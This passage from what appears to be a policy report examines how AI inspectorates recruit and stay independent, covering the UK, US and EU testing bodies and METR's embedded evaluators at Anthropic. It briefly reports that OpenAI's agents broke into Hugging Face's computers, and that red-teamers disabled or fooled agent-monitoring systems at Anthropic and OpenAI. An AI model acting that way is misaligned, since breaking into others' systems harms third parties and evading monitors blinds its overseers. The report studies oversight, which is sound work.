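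A KPMG partner who learned that her audit was on the list reported the leak within the firm. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed several senior people, including its head of audit. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million over the leak and its auditors' cheating on internal training tests. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. Middendorf received a year and a day in prison, Wada nine months, and Holder, who had pleaded guilty, eight months.

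The convictions at trial depended on treating the list as the PCAOB's property, because the fraud law forbids obtaining money or property by deceit. In December 2022 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Blaszczak*, a separate case about a leak from the agency that runs Medicare, that a regulator's confidential plans were not property in that sense. The convictions of Middendorf and Wada were overturned as a result. The SEC's fine stood because it did not rely on the fraud law.

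An international AI inspectorate should not rely on general fraud laws to keep its inspection plans secret, particularly because its inspectors would live and work under many legal systems. The treaty could require every member to make leaking or using an inspection list a specific crime. The inspectorate could also choose sites at random a few days before each visit and tell only the people who have to travel, so that there is less information to leak. This would do little to prevent leaks from resident inspectors, whose daily conversations with company staff already reveal what the team is looking at.

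### What a cooling-off period costs

A cooling-off period bars an official from joining certain employers for a set time after leaving. Under a 2004 law, a senior Fed examiner who was in charge of examining a bank for at least two months of their last year may not work for that bank for one year after leaving. An examiner who breaks the ban can be fined up to $250,000 and barred from the industry for up to five years.

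At first the rule covered only the most senior examiner at each bank. In 2016 the Fed extended it to deputies, team leaders and some other managers, but not to the people who lead horizontal examinations, even though it was relying more on those examinations. The GAO thought their leaders faced much the same temptation.

A one-year ban on joining inspected firms would have made Sweet's information far less useful, because a list of this year's inspections is of little use next year. It would also lengthen the time between a favourable report and any reward for it. But Wada leaked while he was still working for the PCAOB, and a ban would only have delayed the job he wanted. Patent examiners were lenient towards several possible employers, which suggests that people may start earning goodwill years before they leave.

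Banning inspectors from joining the firms they inspected mainly makes recruitment harder. Suppose an engineer who could earn $500,000 a year at an AI company joins the inspectorate for four years, then must go a year without pay because of the ban. The ban costs the engineer $500,000, or $125,000 for each year of service, which would cancel nearly all of a $130,000 salary. Someone who could teach or work for a smaller company during that year would lose less, but the most specialised people, whom the inspectorate most needs, would have the fewest alternatives.

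The inspectorate could pay inspectors during the ban. If it had 100 inspectors who stayed four years on average, 25 would leave each year. Paying each of them $130,000 for the year would cost $3.25 million, adding a quarter to a $13 million salary bill. That is affordable, but the engineer in the example would still lose $370,000 compared with going straight to industry, and would return to AI development after five years away instead of four.

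A ban also removes an incentive the SEC lawyers may have had to do demanding work that future employers would notice. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that regulators, especially the better educated ones, were already staying for shorter periods than before. A long ban on working anywhere in the industry could deter engineers who would have inspected honestly for three years and then gone back to building models.

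A ban limited to companies that the inspector had examined in the past year would be less burdensome. It works best if inspectors stay with one company at a time, since someone who moves between every frontier developer within a year would be barred from all of them. The Fed's review of a departing examiner's last year of work is less burdensome still, and it does not restrict anyone's career. An inspectorate could review the work of everyone who leaves, without waiting to learn who has hired them.

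## Government AI testing institutes in Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain, the United States and the European Union already employ people to test the most advanced AI models. The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. The American centre also needs companies' consent. In 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its work. The EU's AI Office has had the power to demand access since August 2026, but it has to find people who can use it well.

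Each of these bodies answers to one government or, in the EU's case, one group of governments. Their experience is therefore better evidence about whom a public body can recruit than about how to win the trust of rival states.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute is a research organisation inside a government department and has no regulatory powers.

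By spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT, the science and technology ministry that then housed it. Developers can withdraw from these agreements, since no British law obliges them to hand over a model. The agreements have still produced early access. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

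The institute pays well by government standards. Tech Nation's job advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* lists five pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $194,000). Roughly half of this is a "technical allowance" on top of an ordinary civil-service salary. At the highest level, the base salary is £68,770 and the allowance is £76,230. The allowance lets the institute compete for engineers without raising everyone else's pay, but the employer's pension contribution depends only on the base salary.

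The top rate is more than arms inspectors earn but far less than frontier developers pay senior engineers, so the AI Security Institute recruits partly by promising influence. Another of its job advertisements, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers applicants "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office.

Some senior staff have worked for companies the institute tests. Jade Leung, who became its vice-chair in September 2026, once worked at OpenAI. Under the ordinary civil-service rules on conflicts of interest, such staff must declare relevant financial interests and may need permission to take certain jobs for up to two years after leaving. The government wrote these rules for officials in general, few of whom join with shares in a company whose product they will test.

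### The American centre and its three names

The American centre has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

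President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish it by law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

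The American institute's mission has changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center will make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center must also assess "adversary" systems and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the same staff have to test American models and defend American companies' interests abroad.

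The centre has less than a third as many staff as the British institute. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says many regard the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended.

In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to take part in a specific matter that would affect their own finances, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A government engineer who owns OpenAI shares would normally have to sell them, which can be difficult when a company is private, or avoid work on OpenAI's models. Federal ethics rules also generally keep new officials off matters involving an employer they left within the past year. After officials leave the government, the law restricts their lobbying of it but does not generally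 stop them from joining a company whose models they tested.

Political hostility to an appointee's former employer can also end an appointment. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over supervising the centre, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

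### Checking the budgets

Lee and Hedlin's commentary on talks between the United States and China, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, puts the American centre's budget at $15 million a year and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. Official American figures for the centre are lower. Congress's explanatory statement for 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, provides "up to $10,000,000", and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the existing base at $11 million.

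The administration asked Congress to raise this to $27 million for 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes about $1 million of inflation adjustments for NIST's whole AI programme.

The British figure has weaker support. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Both estimates come from the press rather than from government accounts, so $80–90 million is a reasonable but unconfirmed range. On these figures Britain spends about eight times as much as the United States, compared with six times on Lee and Hedlin's numbers.

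NIST's request for an extra $16 million lists 34 new posts, 31 of them with salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. Pay and benefits would take about a third of the money, and much of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and computing services. With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight rapid reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029.

### The EU's AI Office

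The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. The office can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the company to provide access to the model through its usual programming interface or by other means, including access to the source code.

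If a model breaks the rules or poses a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to fix it, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The British and American institutes lack the powers that the EU AI Act gives the EU's AI Office. But the Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, and it mainly covers models that reach the European market. A developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers in California may stay outside the office's authority.

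The Commission normally requires its staff, including those in the AI Office, to be EU citizens, which excludes most American, British and Chinese engineers with experience at frontier developers. It employs many technical specialists on fixed-term contracts. Its rules forbid staff to take instructions from governments and can restrict the jobs they take for two years after leaving. The AI Office had more than 100 employees in 2025, but far fewer could design a test for a dangerous capability, because the total included lawyers, policy officials and people who manage research funding.

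A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts is meant to fill some of the gap. Members must be independent of every AI provider, publicly declare their interests and take no instructions. They can send the office a formal alert about a model, which may lead to an evaluation. The independence rule protects the panel's reputation, but it excludes anyone who currently works at a frontier developer. Most members also have other jobs, so they can advise the office's testers but not replace them.

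| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Annual budget | $80–90 million (press estimates) | $10–11 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total | Over 100, many of them not testers |
| Technical pay | £65,000–145,000 | $143,913–169,279 for most planned posts | EU pay scales |
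| Access to unreleased or closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power over models on the EU market |
| Power over a dangerous model | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw it |

### What the testers have found

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document on how it tested the model and what went wrong. Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre, according to Transformer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows the same pattern.

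Such a vulnerability is typically a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Finding one is good evidence of skill, because the company can repeat the tester's steps to check them. The companies had presumably searched for weaknesses themselves, so the British testers probably found some that their staff had missed.

The comparison may be unfair to the American centre. Its staff may have reported problems privately or had less time with the models, and a team a third of the size will usually find fewer problems. A list of discovered vulnerabilities also cannot show how many remain.

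Some of the American centre's public work concerns Chinese models, which it could test without the developers' permission. NIST reports that the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The centre later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both developers published their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models and check the centre's results. Outsiders cannot do this for American models whose weights remain secret.

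Testers' skills also have to keep up with what the models do. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. If an agent is asked to book a flight, an older test would check only whether it booked the right one. To find out whether it made a serious mistake along the way, a tester must examine every step it took. This takes longer and requires detailed logs, which an outside tester may have to request from the company.

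Good testing is also of limited use if nobody has to act on the results, or if the tests do not cover the relevant harm. According to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the British institute's work before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and she pointed to calls for mandatory vetting. Her complaint is partly about the institute's mandate, because it concentrates on security threats, but it could not have blocked Grok even if it had predicted the images.

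### When a government redirects its testers

In 2026 the American centre had at least as much trouble with its own government as with the companies. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. But NIST's website lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released on 16 June, so the ban either began after that date or did not cover every model. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre's assessments had stopped appearing.

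The centre also had little say when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Its staff seem to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The testers worked in the department that imposed the controls and had relevant evidence, but no official had to consider it.

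In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser and his national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others hoped the move would bring the centre more prominence and money.

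The British institute has benefited from being close to political leaders. According to Transformer, it has more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly because of its staff's personal links. Leung, for example, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such links mean that officials listen to the testers, but someone who advises ministers on AI policy may find it awkward when a test result undermines that policy. An international inspectorate could reduce this risk by giving its testers a legal right to publish without permission from the officials they advise.

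A supportive government can also disrupt its institute. On his first day in office in July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Engineers who have accepted lower pay to work for the government can easily return to industry.

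The British institute also depends on the American government, because most of the models it wants to test are American. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that French and German officials want to rely less on Silicon Valley, partly because Washington has been willing to cut off foreign access to advanced models. If Washington cut off Britain, the institute could lose access to a company's models even if the company wanted to cooperate.

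### The proposal for an industry-funded regulator

In mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind proposed stronger government testing in the United States. OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The effectiveness of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

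Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a third design on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under his plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

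The number of testers would matter as much under this plan as under OpenAI's. If five developers each released six models a year and each review took 30 days, the body would have to complete 30 reviews a year, usually with two or three under way at once. By comparison, NIST would have published eight reports under its expanded 2027 budget.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy specialists, replied to Hassabis in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work but object to important parts of the design. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry's influence by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives can develop their own conflicts of interest.

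The comparison with rating agencies is only partly fair, because a bank could switch to a more generous agency, while a company required to use a single regulator could not. The companies might still press together for a small budget or lenient standards, and any of them could threaten to leave while participation was voluntary.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among separate bodies. Neutral funders would pay for setting the standards, so that companies had no financial influence over what counts as "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, though whoever builds those tools can also affect what the tests detect. Institutions such as RAND, which has long done classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, would run the evaluations.

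They object that companies now decide on access one release at a time and impose non-disclosure agreements. They want each company to promise both money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that the company uses internally but has not released, which would cover part of what the EU's law may miss.

The shortage of testers is harder to solve. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies lend engineers to build the shared tools while the new body trains its own evaluators. The government could pay for students' education in return for a period of service, as American intelligence agencies do. They also want stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a stepping stone to a frontier developer. Scholarships would take years to produce experienced testers, so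 the body would probably have to rely at first on staff borrowed or recently hired from industry.

Unlike FINRA, the body would have to handle classified findings. With early access to every leading American model, it would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its results could help an attacker. The public might learn very little if intelligence agencies controlled it, but its testers might not know which threats to look for if the agencies were not involved. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group of officials with security clearances who would pass on information about threats but not write the tests. The public would see ratings, the company would get detailed confidential findings, and only the cleared officials would see the most dangerous details.

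They also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, because the tests are immature and models change after testing. They would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead, and say openly that early results are provisional. A certificate for good procedures is easier to defend, but it provides less evidence about whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

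### What foreign governments could believe

Other governments can most easily believe a national institute when it reports a problem they can reproduce. If American testers told their British colleagues how to defeat a model's safeguards, the British could try the method themselves. Transformer says the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, although it suggests that the British have done more of this kind of work.

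Reassurance from a national institute is much harder for other governments to accept. When the American centre publishes nothing about an American model, foreigners cannot tell whether its testers found no problem, never got access, or wrote a report that the White House held back. Even an official rating would give other governments little to check if the details behind it were classified.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments. That might reassure allies, but it would do nothing to reassure China, whose models the American centre officially assesses as those of an adversary.

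China has no single equivalent institute whose work the United States could learn to trust. Lee and Hedlin report that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack technical expertise. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot require a company to provide its best models. The government does have wide authority over technology companies, and has sent officials to AI developers to discuss restricting the release of advanced models.

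The AI Office is less exposed to pressure from any one government because EU members share control over the Commission. But Washington is likely to see it as a foreign regulator, and part of the American centre's job is to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. Britain's institute has a better technical record than either body, but it is also close to British intelligence. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as its interim director. That experience may reassure Washington, but it would give Beijing a good reason to refuse him as an inspector.

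## METR inside Anthropic and the market for outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, about as much access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, and it takes no money from those developers. Its staff at Anthropic are probably the closest thing so far to resident inspectors at an AI company. But Anthropic chose METR itself, and no law requires it to keep giving METR access.

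Other outside evaluators have weaker rights, and some still need Anthropic's permission to publish. At OpenAI, two of three safety researchers dismissed that autumn said the company had objected to how they dealt with outside evaluators.

### The terms of METR's access

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators work on Anthropic's premises with access comparable to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed such "embedded" evaluators in an essay on 12 September and named METR as a suitable candidate, so the company selected its own assessor. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says experts worry about the independence of evaluators whom the companies choose.

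METR's record offers some reassurance that Anthropic was not looking for a lenient reviewer. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems automating research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR then issued an updated review, in which it anticipated changes to the public version of the report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no fee for risk assessments, so Anthropic cannot threaten to stop paying it. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because the evaluators see much of the company through systems that Anthropic runs. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic supplies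 the team's laptops and office space and gives it access to internal tools.

Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. This may be more useful than the laptops. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Someone who is in the office every day can also hear about problems they did not know to ask about.

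NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (how a model is built) remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third could matter a great deal because METR has already used architecture as evidence about risk.

Many advanced models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. In spring 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that monitoring their reasoning was likely to work, partly because none of the models could reason at length without writing it down. METR drew that conclusion from information about the models' architecture. If a company later built a model that could reason at length without writing it down, an evaluator not allowed to know the architecture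 would have to infer the change from tests.

UA.News instead describes the exclusions as categories of information that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. An evaluator needs to see the architecture to take it into account and warn that something is wrong, but does not need to publish it.

Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR has also said its report will describe the limits of its access. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to hide a finding without anyone noticing, but readers still cannot judge whether a redacted passage matters. An international inspectorate could send such disputes to a referee who is cleared to read the full text.

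A company can more easily stop hosting an evaluator than censor it. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and could ask it to leave without a regulator's approval. METR's main protection is probably the embarrassment this would cause Anthropic, since people would ask what METR had found. That protection depends on public attention, and it would be weaker at a company that cared little about its reputation for safety.

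### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and so far only METR has the highest.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, but subject to redactions the evaluator can publicly dispute | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

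SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Starting small is reasonable, because a new evaluator has to learn how the models work and show that it can keep secrets. But it also means that the company SecureBio is assessing will decide whether to expand SecureBio's role. Anthropic might withhold the extra access and rights after a harsh first report, even without giving that as the reason.

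Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty would test models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. NDTV reports that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

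Accenture has a conflict of interest. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat supports that view, although the researchers also assigned the auditors at random and checked their work.

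### What METR has published since October

METR's list of publications, *Novedades*, has no entry up to 24 November 2026 that is described as the embedded team's work. By then METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claims about models misbehaving when the stakes are high. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

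The second review came out on 5 November. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, describes how METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models' ability to do "well specified tasks" was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in computing power as the reason, and guessed that much of the speed-up came from using AI to improve AI. It cautioned that progress on less clearly defined work might not have accelerated as much.

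METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the public version could not have made that comparison, which is good evidence that private access improves an assessment.

But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on dangerous capabilities, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might give others "a road map" for going faster. The second reason deserves some weight even if one doesn't care about Anthropic's profits, because a safety report that helped everyone accelerate would partly defeat its purpose. But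 Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a large financial interest in keeping its secrets and in how its safety record looked.

McCandlish said this review was separate from the work of the six evaluators embedded at Anthropic. The review therefore shows what METR can do with data that Anthropic hands over. The embedded evaluators have yet to show how much more they can learn from inside the company.

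### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation.

On 8 October Korbak and two other AI safety researchers at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that the company had dismissed them the week before. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the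 ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not link her own dismissal to contact with an evaluator, but warned that OpenAI's remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

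OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly said what the three did. It says it agrees with their recommendation to keep working with outside researchers.

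Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public evidence. The two accounts may both be true, because someone whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to send it. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. If so, either he and OpenAI disagreed about which details were sensitive, or OpenAI objected to something else.

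Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Two weeks later METR published the results of a joint project. One METR staff member and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and they found several new weaknesses. The publication suggests that OpenAI had not stopped working with METR, although the testers may have done the work before the dispute.

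The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators, whichever side is right. An engineer who is unsure what he or she may share will find it safest to say nothing. Anthropic tells its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, but that is weaker than a promise that nobody will lose a job for answering an evaluator's question. An inspectorate's founding treaty could include that promise and list the few kinds of information that employees must clear with a security officer before sharing. Employees would then know what they could say, and companies would find it harder to fire them on a vague pretext of mishandling information.

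### Who controls the report

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon said they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, at least with some evaluators, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

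Anthropic told Reuters that the demand for significant control was not part of every discussion it had. It said that returning evaluators control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of a report. Its usual practice is to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The value of this practice depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that let an AI company bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can suppress much of a report without claiming a veto.

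The companies fear that embedded evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. One precaution under discussion is to have company employees watch the evaluators work. METR has proposed private interviews with developers' staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. A company observer would defeat the purpose of a private interview, because few people will criticise their boss in front of a colleague who may report it.

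The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. In the second, which began in early May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems for internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. It tightened its security rules and monitoring after the first incident and had an outside firm check for further damage.

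### Donations, free tokens and scarce people

METR gets most of its money from donations. It names charitable foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. A Chinese company might therefore doubt METR's independence from Western governments, even if an American company had no complaint.

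METR's rules on industry money have become stricter. Barnes wrote in an earlier post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept any money from employees of frontier AI companies, or any money given at their direction.

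METR still accepts free use of the companies' models for its evaluations and research. Barnes rightly listed this among its conflicting incentives, because an organisation that runs large experiments every week would be hurt by losing it. METR could use its donations to pay for publicly available models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones, which are often the models an evaluator most needs to examine.

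Money has become less of a problem for METR. Its *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had said that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in all. However, donors choose what to support and may lose interest when AI is less in the news, so a private nonprofit cannot count on them for as long as an inspection agreement might last.

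People are harder to find. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. If Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each wanted a team of six as well, the five teams would need 30 people, more than METR lists even before counting anyone to develop the tests. Sharing staff between companies would help, but another precaution Reuters describes would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

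METR has grown partly by recruiting from leading PhD programmes and by giving permanent jobs to its best contractors. These hires do not hold shares in the companies they assess, but teaching them what to look for takes time. METR was cautious about auditing in the past. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. It adds that any expansion would depend on hiring enough people without neglecting research, and on whether companies and governments wanted outsiders to do the job.

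Accenture can expand much faster than METR. If Accenture and Anthropic each spend $1 billion over five years, their combined spending will average $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised in six months. The largest evaluator may then work for a fee, unless governments or donors pay for an alternative.

### Can six people inspect a company?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks six people is far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says a team that size will spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and will leave something unread. He compares it with security audits in which two people find real faults in the places they had time to check. Large banks, he adds, get teams of resident examiners who work from procedures established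 over decades.

John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomes the arrangement as "exactly the type of oversight" people have been asking for. Neither man is writing about an inspection he has seen, and security firms stand to gain from demand for outside testing.

METR's earlier projects show that even one person can find something important. In March 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But that was a narrow task with a clear measure of success. METR also noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

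A small team is more likely to miss a rare problem than a common one. Suppose the team has time to read a tenth of the company's incident reports and picks them at random. If 20 reports show the same fault, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only one report shows it, the chance is 10%. Six evaluators could therefore judge a company's general habits well and still miss a single concealed disaster. They would do much worse if the company chose which reports they read, which is a good reason to insist on direct access to its systems.

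Krell would test Anthropic's sincerity by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. METR would need to find them first.

### AI Assurance Levels

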